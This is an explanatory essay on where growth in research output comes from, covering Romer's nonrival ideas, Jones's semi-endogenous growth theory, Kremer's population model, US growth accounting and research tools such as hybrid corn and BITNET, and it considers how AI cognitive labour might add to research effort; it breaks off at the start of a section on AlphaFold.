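# Where growth in research output comes from, and what AI cognitive labour changes

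## What is research output, and what goes into producing it?

Research output is the new knowledge that research yields over some period, such as a vaccine, a mathematical result, a hardier strain of rice or a cheaper way to make solar panels. Economists call each piece of this knowledge an idea, meaning something that raises what people can produce and that any number of people can use at once. They study ideas because rising incomes seem to depend on them. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) attributes such growth in the very long run to a rising number of people looking for ideas.

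Until recently, a person had to choose the research question, design the test and make sense of the result. Instruments and later computers helped, but the supply of researchers limited how fast research could go. AI systems now do part of this thinking. How much they increase research output depends on how much an extra researcher adds and what research needs besides thought. Economists were asking about both well before such systems existed.

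### Why one idea can serve everyone

Industry uses much the same raw materials as it did a century ago, but the instructions for combining them have changed. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of iron oxide, which people once used only as a pigment and later put on plastic tape to record video. Romer built a theory of growth on the fact that such instructions are nonrival, which means that one person's use of them doesn't prevent another's. A computer is rival, as is an hour of a surgeon's time, but once somebody has worked out a computer's design, a thousand factories can follow it without using it up.

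Skills and designs are both intangible, but Romer distinguishes them using the ability to add as an example. That ability belongs to a particular person, so it can be used in only one place at a time, and it is lost when that person dies. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. A design outlives its author, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

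Although ideas are nonrival, inventors can still limit who uses them. A patent lets an inventor stop other firms from making the invention, and secrecy can also stop them for a while. But other inventors can read the patent and learn from it, which is why Romer treats the whole stock of past ideas as open to every researcher.

Nonrivalry leads to increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling every input more than doubles output. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. The firm can double production by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, without a second design. If it also doubled its engineering time to 20,000 hours, and this produced a 30-megabyte drive, it would make twice as many drives, each holding 50% more. Doubling every input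 would then triple the total storage it sells.

Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. A new computer makes one worker more productive, so a million workers need a million computers, and income depends on computers per person. But somebody had to invent the spreadsheet only once for all of them to use it. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a solution of salts and sugar in water, in the right proportions, that saves children with diarrhoea from fatal dehydration. Any number of parents can use the same recipe.

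The stock of ideas that a country's growth draws on is close to the whole world's. As Jones remarks, nobody thinks that Luxembourg grows only on ideas from Luxembourg. Nonrivalry means that everyone could use an idea, but in practice patents restrict its use, and people sometimes forget what they knew, as happened with Roman concrete.

### The idea production function

Economists use an equation called the idea production function to describe how ideas are produced. It relates growth in the stock of ideas (A) to research effort (R), the total input to research adjusted for its quality. The equation also includes two other quantities, which need explaining first.

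Doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate of discovery, because some of them will be working towards the same result. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect and describe it with a parameter, λ (lambda), which is lower when more of the extra effort is duplicated. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

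Their other nickname is "fishing out", for the tendency of each further advance to take more work once researchers have made the easier ones. The letter β (beta) measures how quickly this happens as the stock of ideas grows. The equation, in units that make any constant equal to one, is:

**growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)**

The left side is a percentage rate, so β describes how much harder it gets to make a proportional improvement, such as making a process 1 per cent better. If β is 1, a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount to the stock every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier ideas help the team add more each year, but not enough to keep the percentage from falling. If β is above 1, the team adds a smaller absolute amount each year.

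Romer's own version set λ to 1 and β to 0, so a constant number of researchers would raise knowledge by a constant percentage forever. He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and defended the assumption by saying that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial economies contradicted it. If β were 0, growth should have sped up as the research workforce grew, but growth rates did not rise even though the workforce grew a great deal. Jones kept the rest of Romer's model but let ideas get harder to find, which gave what economists call semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, growth still comes from research that people choose to do, but it lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing.

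This is demanding. Suppose, for example, that λ = 1, β = 3 (roughly the value Jones infers for the US economy as a whole), and ideas are growing at 1 per cent a year.

1. After a year A is 1 per cent larger, so A³ is about 3 per cent larger.
2. The same research effort would now give growth of about 0.97 per cent instead of 1 per cent.
3. To hold growth at 1 per cent, effort has to rise by 3 per cent, and by another 3 per cent the year after.

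Research effort that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years. The stock of ideas takes about 70 years to double, and by then the world needs eight times its original research effort to keep ideas growing at the same rate. In general, the long-run growth rate of ideas equals λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, effort would have to grow by 6 per cent a year to sustain the same growth in ideas.

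All of this treats β as fixed, but there is no deep reason why it should be. Jones compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins may follow poor ones and the diamonds may run out.

### One-off gains and lasting growth

Suppose, in the same example, the research workforce doubles overnight and then resumes growing at 3 per cent a year. Growth in ideas jumps from 1 to 2 per cent. But the stock of ideas is now growing faster than the growth in the workforce can sustain, so further improvements get harder more quickly than before, and growth slows. Jones calculates that it falls halfway back, to 1.5 per cent, after 14 years. It eventually returns to 1 per cent, leaving the stock of ideas permanently about 26 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been (a factor of the cube root of two).

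Economists call this a level effect, meaning that the economy moves to a higher path and then grows at its old rate. A growth effect is a permanent change in the growth rate. In this model, that requires a permanent change in how fast effort grows. If effort permanently grew at 6 per cent a year instead of 3, the growth rate of ideas would double.

Level effects can still be very large, and they can unfold so slowly that nobody alive at the time could tell them from growth effects by watching the growth rate. Suppose β is 0.2 and everything else in the example is adjusted to keep the starting growth rate at 1 per cent. After a single doubling of the workforce, the growth rate takes about 200 years to fall halfway back to 1 per cent, and the stock of ideas eventually ends up 32 times larger than it would have been.

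Better education raises the level of researchers' productivity but not its long-run growth rate. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, 20 years of schooling multiplies productivity by a fixed amount, and the next generation, with the same 20 years, gets the same multiple. For schooling to raise research quality without end, a child whose parents have twice the human capital (roughly, the skill that comes from education and training) would have to learn twice as much per hour at school. Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

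AI could have either effect. An AI tool that makes every scientist twice as productive and then stops improving gives a level effect, like the overnight doubling. AI systems that supply a growing amount of thinking could give a growth effect for as long as that amount keeps growing.

### What research effort is made of

In the equation, R stands for everything that goes into research. It includes the number of people and their quality, meaning their training, experience and talent. It also includes the tools that help them think, from libraries to statistical software. Other inputs are not cognitive, such as microscopes and reagents, manual work at the bench, and the months spent waiting for cells to grow or for patients in a trial to get better.

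Growth theorists mostly left that last group out. In Romer's model, research uses only human capital and existing knowledge, so ordinary labour and equipment "do not enter at all". He called this assumption extreme and made it to keep the algebra solvable. It does little harm as long as laboratories add people and equipment in proportion, because the number of researchers is then a reasonable proxy for all the inputs. But if one input becomes a thousand times more plentiful while the others stay fixed, combining them into a single variable, R, hides the imbalance between them.

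Cognitive labour is the thinking involved in research, whether a person or an AI does it. It includes reading the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, writing the code to analyse it and deciding what to try next, but not physical work, equipment or waiting. In a drug trial, choosing the compound and dose and analysing the results are cognitive labour, but the year in which patients take the drug is not. The boundary is rough in places (a technician who notices that a culture has turned an odd colour is doing both cognitive and physical work), but clear enough for most purposes.

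*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts human and AI research effort on one scale. It defines human cognitive effort as the number of researchers times their average productivity. It defines AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much as the research-relevant thinking of all running AI systems. "Remote" here means that these hypothetical researchers can read, reason and write code but cannot do physical lab work.

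AI also blurs Romer's contrast between designs and skills. The ability to add was rival because it was tied to a human body, but a program that adds is a design, and copying it costs almost nothing. The skill in a trained AI system is a design in the same sense, although each running copy needs a computer, which is rival.

Even the human part of R is hard to count. Statistics on research and development (R&D) leave out most of the effort of starting a new firm. Jones notes that most measured R&D is in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers, and he suspects that official figures undercount research effort in general.

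### Measuring the output

Nobody can observe ideas directly in comparable units, so economists use stand-ins. The same decades can look like a slump or a boom depending on the stand-in they choose.

The broadest measure of research output is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. If a country produces more with the same workers and machines, better ideas are the natural explanation. TFP covers the whole economy and weights ideas by their economic value. It also picks up changes that have nothing to do with research. For example, TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, which Jones attributes to misallocation, with workers and capital ending up in the wrong firms. TFP can miss good ideas too. Oral rehydration therapy costs very little, and the lives it saves barely affect a measure based on the value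 of goods sold.

Measures of technical performance avoid that problem by following one technology in its own units. Economists have used the number of transistors on a chip, the yield of corn and wheat, and death rates from cancer and heart disease. Misallocation and bad price statistics do not distort a transistor count. But each measure covers only one field, and only the aspect somebody chose to count. Measures in different units cannot sensibly be added together, and an invention that opens up a new field has no earlier series to compare it with.

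Patents come closer to counting individual ideas, and they cover many industries. They miss ideas that firms keep secret or that the law does not allow them to patent, and a raw count gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a major one. Scientific papers cover the basic research that patents leave out, but a raw count of them has the same weighting problem. Paper counts can also rise without any increase in knowledge, because writing has become easier or because universities reward publication.

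These differences are behind an ongoing dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find. US productivity growth has been fairly flat while R&D spending has risen, which is usually taken to mean that they are. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of R&D had risen, while firms' average growth, after accounting for growth in their patents, had fallen. This suggests that firms produce ideas as readily as ever, but that those ideas lead to less growth. However, the conclusion depends on patents being a consistent measure of ideas. If firms now patent smaller inventions than they did in 1980, patents per dollar of R&D would rise without any increase in ideas.

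Going back to productivity as the measure does not settle the matter. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, uses total factor productivity and finds that the returns to R&D have risen sharply, even though economy-wide productivity growth has stagnated. The paper also finds sharply rising rivalry over technology, which may partly explain the difference, because a firm that gains by making a competitor's product obsolete adds less to the economy than to itself.

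What to expect from AI depends on why growth has been slow. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, describes AI as an army of researchers. That army would be the right remedy if growth has been slow because each researcher now achieves less. But if firms already have the ideas and fail to turn them into growth, it would mostly add to the ideas the economy isn't using.

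## How much did population, education and recruitment into research contribute?

Research effort can grow because there are more people, a larger share of them do research, or researchers are better trained. Until the last two centuries, hardly anyone had much schooling and almost nobody did research for a living, so very long-run history offers the best evidence for the effect of population size alone.

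### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models world population over the last million years using two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use all of these inventions because ideas are nonrival. The second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that when people learn to produce more food, their numbers rise until income per person is back where it was. Together, these assumptions create a feedback loop in which a larger population invents more, and its inventions allow the population to grow further.

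1. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population. (This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0, counting everybody as a researcher.)
2. Technology determines how many people the land can feed. Extra workers on the same land each produce less, but if land accounts for a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people at the same income.
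3. Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms, so its growth rate is also proportional to its size.

Animal populations with plenty of food grow at a constant percentage rate, and those short of food grow more slowly as their numbers rise. In Kremer's model, by contrast, a human population that is twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Mathematically, such growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Three electrical engineers fitted a similar curve in 1960 and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

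The Malthusian half of the model has some independent support. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that in the centuries up to 1500, better technology and more productive land had no significant effect on income per person.

Kremer's population figures show growth speeding up. World population rose by less than 0.001 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it rose by 2 per cent a year. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth, and differences in population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. There should have been no such relationship if technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population.

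The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends heavily on the periods since 1900, when both population and its growth rate were far higher than before. In 4000 BC there were about 7 million people, and their number was growing by 0.07 per cent a year. By AD 800 the population was some thirty times as large, at about 220 million, but it was growing by only 0.09 per cent a year.

Many of the early figures are also little more than guesses. Kremer points out that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because a count that is too low makes the growth that follows it look too high. Errors that came from a theory would be more worrying, and Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplies most of the figures, often inferred a population from their view of its economy. Kremer replies that they seem to have imagined population jumping after a major invention and then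 levelling off, which his model does not predict. He also gets similar results from three other sets of estimates.

The prediction still holds if ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder too quickly. With β = 1, the growth rate of population rises with population to the power of 2/3, instead of in proportion to it. Each further unit of β lowers that exponent by another 1/3. At β = 3, the value that Jones infers for the modern US economy, population would grow at a constant percentage rate whatever its size. But an exponent of about 1 fits Kremer's data best. Perhaps ideas got harder to find more slowly in the past, or land accounted for less than a third of output. Larger populations may also have made each inventor more productive, for example by bringing inventors together in cities.

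### Regions that the sea cut off

The world as a whole has only one population history, so Kremer compared regions that were separated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when melting ice raised the sea over several land bridges. Five regions then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have developed technology faster.

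| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | none | 0 |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, farms and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. Tasmanians had neither, and archaeological finds show that they had lost the skill of making bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking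 in order of initial population would be 1 in 24.

A 1 in 24 chance is suggestive, but land area may matter for reasons other than population. A bigger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would help farming however many people lived there. The model also predicts population densities less well than it predicts the ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the figure in the table. Even to match the Old World, he had to assume a much stronger effect of population than his figures for the whole world suggest.

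### Why China did not industrialise first

On the figures Kremer uses, China had 330 million people in 1800 and Europe had 180 million, but industrialisation began in Britain. Economic historians such as Joel Mokyr explain this by culture and institutions, including whether people believed useful knowledge could improve their lives, whether they could argue freely about it, and whether inventors could expect a reward.

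Kremer replies first that ideas cross borders, so a country's own population need not determine how advanced it is. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was richer because it had the skills and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere. Second, he allows that people in poor countries may invent less. A larger population could then reduce the total number of inventions by making everyone poorer, but only if a person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income.

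Kremer accepts that institutions may matter more than population size when comparing countries, or the same country over a short period, and these comparisons cover most of what historians want to explain. Population may help to explain why the world produced more inventions in the eighteenth century than in the Bronze Age, but it does not explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain rather than China. His account of the long trend is also open to dispute, because it depends on changes in institutions being unrelated to population. If rewards for inventors improved over the same centuries in which population grew, his method would attribute some of the effect of institutions to population.

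The pattern has also broken down since about 1970. With the 4.45 billion people alive in 1980, Kremer's regression implies population growth of 2.3 per cent a year, but the actual rate was 1.8 per cent, and growth has slowed further while population has kept rising. Kremer's explanation is that technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so incomes rose, and richer people had fewer children. On this account, better technology no longer leads to faster population growth, but a larger population still produces more ideas.

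However, the simplest form of that second link doesn't fit recent history. World population more than doubled between 1950 and 1990. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to population, it would have more than doubled too, but productivity growth in the rich countries did not. Kremer therefore also considers Jones's version, in which lasting growth depends on how fast the population is growing rather than its size.

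### Where 2 per cent a year came from

In semi-endogenous growth theory, long-run growth in income per person equals the population growth rate multiplied by γ (gamma), which measures the overall strength of increasing returns. In the earlier example, doubling the research workforce eventually made the stock of ideas 26 per cent larger, which corresponds to a γ of one third.

Jones uses this theory to show that population growth did not cause most past growth, even though it is the theory's only lasting source of growth. US income per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since 1950, and he divides that growth as follows.

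| Source | Percentage points a year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Education of workers | 0.5 | Almost one more year of schooling each decade, worth about 5 per cent in output |
| Share of people in work | 0.2 | A rise from about 55 to 62 per cent, as more women took jobs |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | An estimate of the gain from less discrimination |
| Rising share of people in research | 0.7 | What is left after the other sources |
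| Population | 0.3 | Labour force growth of 1 per cent a year, times a γ of one third |

Equipment and buildings are missing because the amount of capital grew in line with output, so it added nothing to growth by this method.

The education figure reflects a large change in a short time. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that in 1940 fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school and about 5 per cent had completed four years of college. By 1993 more than 80 per cent had finished high school and more than 20 per cent had completed four years of college. Economists value a year of schooling by how much more people earn with it, usually 5 to 7 per cent.

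Allocation of talent means whether people end up in the jobs they are best at. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court. When she graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, the only private-sector job she could get was as a legal secretary. In 1960, 94 per cent of American doctors, lawyers and managers were white men, and by 2010 the figure was 60 per cent. Jones uses an estimate by Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues that this opening up of the professions added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, though he says the figure is provisional. But other research suggests that the allocation of resources among manufacturing firms got worse, although much of that apparent decline may be measurement error.

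The figures for research and population are even less certain. After subtracting education, employment and allocation, Jones has 1 percentage point of growth left, which he attributes to new ideas. The split between a growing labour force and a growing share of people in research depends on γ, and he cannot work out both γ and the growth of the research share from a single number, so he assumes that γ is one third. Population then contributes 0.33 points, and the remaining 0.67 implies that the share of people in research rose by 2 per cent a year. He did not measure that rise, which is one reason he calls the exercise "back of the envelope".

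Other values of γ give a different split. If γ were one half, population and the share of people in research would each contribute 0.5 points. If it were one quarter, population would contribute 0.25 points and the research share 0.75. Population cannot account for more than 1 point, or half of all growth, unless the research share fell.

The share of workers doing research almost certainly did not fall. According to Jones, scientists and engineers in R&D rose from about 0.25 per cent of US workers in 1950 to more than 0.75 per cent in 1993. The share therefore grew by about 2.6 per cent a year, close to the 2 per cent he later inferred. This is only a rough check, because American growth also draws on research in Germany, Japan and elsewhere, and nobody knows exactly how much of that research to count.

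In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Fernald and Jones (2014) estimated γ from measured research effort instead of assuming it. From 1950 to 2007, research effort grew by 4.2 per cent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.6 per cent, which gives a γ of 0.38. They attributed 1.2 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour to the rising share of people in research, and 0.4 points each to education and population. Their figure for research is higher than the 0.7 in the table partly because they did not account separately for better allocation of talent, so any growth from that source is counted as growth from ideas.

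In each of these calculations, population growth accounts for about a fifth of growth or less. But the calculations share a theory and an author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent calculations would be. The theory assumes that population growth is the only lasting source of growth, so the calculations don't test that claim.

Growth was steady, which is puzzling if most of it came from temporary sources. A single rise in schooling should produce a burst of growth that fades. Jones argues that growth stayed steady because schooling and the share of people in research rose slightly every year. A long run of these small bursts looks the same as permanent growth at 2 per cent, and the difference would show only after schooling and the research share stopped rising.

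Comparisons between countries tend to find that those with faster-growing populations get richer more slowly. This does not contradict the theory. Because countries share ideas, one country's population growth has little effect on the ideas available to it, but it spreads the country's investment over more workers, which holds income down.

### From schooling to inventing

The 0.5 points for education come from the schooling of workers in general. A nurse or a machinist with more schooling produces more, even if nobody has a new idea. For simplicity, Jones assumes that researchers' own education stayed the same. If they became better trained and so found more ideas, the gain would be counted in the 0.7 points for the research share, which is the growth the other sources leave unexplained. The accounts therefore do not measure how much growth came from better-educated researchers.

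Education must have contributed something, because much modern research is impossible without long training. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, contrasts the stirrup, which took knowledge of horses and some familiarity with leather and iron to invent, with a Covid-19 vaccine, which took a doctoral-level understanding of how to manipulate RNA, and much else. In Kenny's account, population size matters most when technology is simple, and education matters more as technology advances. Better technology also makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them for longer. Education then speeds up technological progress while slowing population growth, until the returns to further education start to decline too.

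More schooling does not automatically produce more inventors. A study by Bell, Chetty and colleagues, which Jones summarises, found that children who grow up around inventors are much more likely to become inventors themselves. Girls, children of some races and children in poor neighbourhoods get less of this exposure, even when their early mathematics scores match those of other children. Because the scores match, a difference in ability is a less likely explanation for who becomes an inventor. The study uses the term "lost Einsteins" for people who might have become inventors with more exposure. A child who is good at mathematics but has never met an inventor may never consider inventing as a career.

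Women, one of the missing groups, made up 4 per cent of US inventors in 1976 and still only 12 per cent in 2020, according to research on patent records by Brouillette that Jones cites. Brouillette estimates that removing the barriers behind this gap could raise annual growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century, about as much as population growth contributes in Jones's accounts.

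The largest pool of missed talent is in countries that were until recently too poor to do much research. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, or more, yet in 1970 they added almost nothing to the world's research. That has changed quickly in China. Fernald and Jones report that it awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but 25 per cent more than the United States by 2010.

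Jones calculates that, with γ at one third, tripling the number of researchers in the world would eventually make income per person 44 per cent higher than otherwise, and a sevenfold increase would make it 91 per cent higher. If half of the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. The calculation assumes that the new researchers would be equal to the existing ones, which could be wrong in either direction. Some would spend years catching up with work already done elsewhere. But recruiting from everybody, rather than from a fortunate minority, would also give the world more exceptionally able people to choose from.

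### When the other sources run out

Almost every source of growth in Jones's accounts has a limit. The share of people in work cannot exceed 100 per cent. Moving people into the jobs where their talent is most useful brings no further gain once everybody is in the right job. Even recruiting the missing Einsteins is a one-off gain, however long it takes.

Years of schooling cannot rise indefinitely because lives are finite. Americans born in the 1880s had about seven years of schooling, and those born in the 1970s had almost fourteen. Life expectancy rose proportionally far less, so people spent a growing share of their lives at school. The rise in schooling already seems to have stopped. About 85 per cent of young Americans finish high school and about a third finish a four-year degree, and Jones notes that both figures have been roughly flat since the 1990s. Schooling could still rise if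 people lived longer, but each rise would have only a level effect.

The share of workers in research could rise much further. If the share is 0.75 per cent and grows by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 130 years to reach 10 per cent. The increase may slow well before then, because people also want nurses, builders and teachers. The United States has already had to commit a rising share of its income to keep growth steady. Jones reports that investment in R&D, software and entertainment such as films rose from about 1 per cent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 per cent in recent years.

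Growth in the number of researchers has slowed too. In the United States it fell from 3.4 per cent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 per cent between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent. Adding China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, although Jones is unsure how much of China's research extends the frontier and how much catches up with it. If the American slowdown were permanent and the rest of the world followed, the theory implies that long-run growth would eventually fall by the same proportion, nearly two fifths.

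Population is different because people produce more people. If every generation has the same number of children per woman, and that number is above about two, population grows by a constant percentage each generation. This growth has no mathematical limit, but physical limits would eventually stop it. Jones mentions that a colony of bacteria doubling every twenty minutes would weigh as much as the Earth within two days.

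If population were the only factor still contributing, with a γ of one third and population growth of 1 per cent a year, income per person would grow by about 0.3 per cent a year. At 0.3 per cent, income takes more than 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

This prediction comes from one theory, and Jones lists several ways it could fail. Official figures may miss some skills people learn outside school, research effort may have risen less than it seems, and misallocation may still have much further to fall. Fernald and Jones add that nobody knows how hard future ideas will be to find, since the next ones could be easier than the last or there could be none left.

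Even 0.3 per cent may be too optimistic, because it assumes that population keeps growing by 1 per cent a year. Between 2015 and 2020, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population constant without immigration. The figure was 1.3 in Italy and Spain, 1.7 in China and 2.2 in India. In the theory, the small difference between an average of 2.2 and one of 1.9 determines whether living standards rise forever or stop rising.

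A shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, all future research adds up to about 100 years of work by today's researchers. Jones derives a formula for the level at which the stock of ideas would settle. If the stock is growing by 1 per cent a year when the decline begins, with λ = 1 and β = 3, it will rise by a further 59 per cent and then level off. Even if ideas did not get harder to find (β = 0), it would level off at about 2.7 times its starting value. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, after a book about falling birth rates. In this outcome, living standards stagnate while the population slowly disappears.

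That would take centuries, and a slow decline in growth is less alarming than it sounds. Kenny expects progress to slow, but he also thinks that ten billion people living sustainably near a slowly advancing frontier would exceed the most utopian hopes of earlier generations. He recommends extending the period of rapid progress by opening research to many more of the people it now excludes. In the theory, this only delays the slowdown, and growth can continue with a constant or shrinking population only if something other than people adds to research effort. Jones considers AI the candidate with the greatest potential and the most uncertainty.

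## What did better research tools add, and why did they not replace the researcher?

Tools have added to research effort for centuries, and better tools could in principle have contributed as much as population growth did. Their actual contribution is hard to measure because tools improved as the number of researchers grew, and the usual measures of research effort count people.

### Storing, observing and calculating

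Printing, scientific journals and the internet store and spread knowledge, which makes it easier for researchers to find out what other people already know. A scribe could take months to copy a long book, whereas a printer could produce hundreds of copies from one setting of type. Ideas were nonrival before printing too, but scholars could use only the ones that reached them. Journals also reduce duplication, which means a higher λ in the equation, because a chemist who reads that somebody else has already run an experiment can run a different one.

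Microscopes, telescopes and DNA sequencers make observation cheaper or make it possible at all. But making one step cheap can leave the next as the obstacle, as happened with sequencing. DNA specifies the order of amino acids, the small molecules that link into a chain to form a protein. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), sequencing became so cheap from the mid-2000s that public databases now contain the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. But a protein's function depends on the shape into which its chain folds, and a sequencer doesn't reveal shapes. Experimenters have worked out the shapes of fewer than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

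Other tools made it easier to calculate an answer from a formula and some measurements. A table of logarithms turns a multiplication into an addition, which is much quicker by hand. Observatories later employed people, called "computers", to work through long calculations, and electronic computers eventually took over that work. Calculating by hand is cognitive labour, so AI is not the first technology to take over some of the thinking in research.

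### Hybrid corn and the invention of a method of inventing

Some inventions are mainly useful for making other inventions. The standard example is the breeding of hybrid corn, which Griliches (1957) described in *Hybrid Corn* as the "invention of a method of invention" (recalled in Evenson and Kislev, 2005).

Crossing genetically different plants can produce hybrids that grow more vigorously and yield more than either parent line. Darwin knew the principle, but the modern procedure dates from about 1918, and American farmers could not buy hybrid seed in quantity until the 1930s. Hybrid seed yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than the older, open-pollinated varieties.

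No single corn hybrid suited the whole country. A strain bred for the length of Iowa's growing season would do well to the east or west but worse to the north or south, and the Southeast had its own insects and diseases. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, stressed that breeders therefore had to repeat the whole process for each locality. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. Good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s, so it would be unfair to blame southern farmers for the delay.

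Where breeders spent their time and money determined which regions got hybrid corn first. Seed companies started where they expected the largest profits, in the heart of the Corn Belt. Publicly funded experiment stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin also did far more breeding than corn's importance in their states would suggest, which is one reason hybrids spread north faster than south. The hybrid breeding method made each new strain cheaper to develop, but people still had to decide which strains to develop and then test them in the field.

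A method for inventing new strains of corn is worth more than any one strain, because breeders can reuse it in other places and in later decades. But a method that stops improving raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate, so tools can keep growth higher only if they keep improving or new ones keep arriving.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern apply Griliches's idea to machine learning. They distinguish robots, which mostly automate existing tasks, from deep learning, in which large neural networks learn patterns from examples. They call deep learning a potential "general-purpose" method of invention because prediction from data might help in many fields, whereas hybrid breeding helps only with crops. One of their examples is Atomwise, a start-up that trains neural networks to predict which molecules will be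 biologically active and so might make good drugs. By the company's own assessment, its system far surpasses conventional software.

Cockburn and colleagues find strong evidence that research on learning systems has shifted towards applications since 2009, and they expect researchers to do less routine, labour-intensive work as a result. The shift is evidence that researchers have adopted the method, but not of how much more they discover with it. Measuring that requires comparing researchers who have such a tool with similar researchers who don't.

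### A computer network for universities

BITNET, an early network that carried email and files between universities, allows such a comparison because universities joined it at different times. It first linked Yale and the City University of New York in May 1981, and it had 66 members by 1984 and 225 by 1990.

Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, tracked which pairs among 270 American universities published papers together each year from 1981 to 1991 in seven leading electrical engineering journals. They compared pairs in which both universities had joined BITNET with pairs in which one or neither had. Having both on the network raised the chance of collaboration by about 40 per cent, although only about one pair in 750 published together in an average year.

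Collaboration between two universities did not rise in the years before BITNET connected them, or when only one of them had joined. We would expect both results if the network itself made the difference, since email is no use to a researcher whose colleague can't receive it. They make it less likely that BITNET looks more useful than it was because universities that were already improving joined sooner.

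Collaboration increased most between top and middle-ranking universities, with the chance that such a pair would collaborate rising by 133 per cent. Among these pairs, the effect was greatest when both universities were in the same area. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that BITNET made it easier to divide the work. A university with expensive lasers could run an experiment and send the data across town for somebody else to analyse. They acknowledge other possible explanations.

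They also say they cannot tell whether research became more productive overall. The seven journals published a fairly constant number of papers, so more joint papers meant fewer from single universities. The number of patents is not limited in this way. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in new teams and on subjects close to science. Corporate inventors without university connections showed no such increase, so a general boom in patenting is an unlikely explanation. BITNET therefore probably raised research output, largely by helping researchers work with more people.

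### AlphaFold and the experiments it was expected to replace

Cheap sequencing had left researchers with the problem of working out proteins' shapes. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, addressed it by predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

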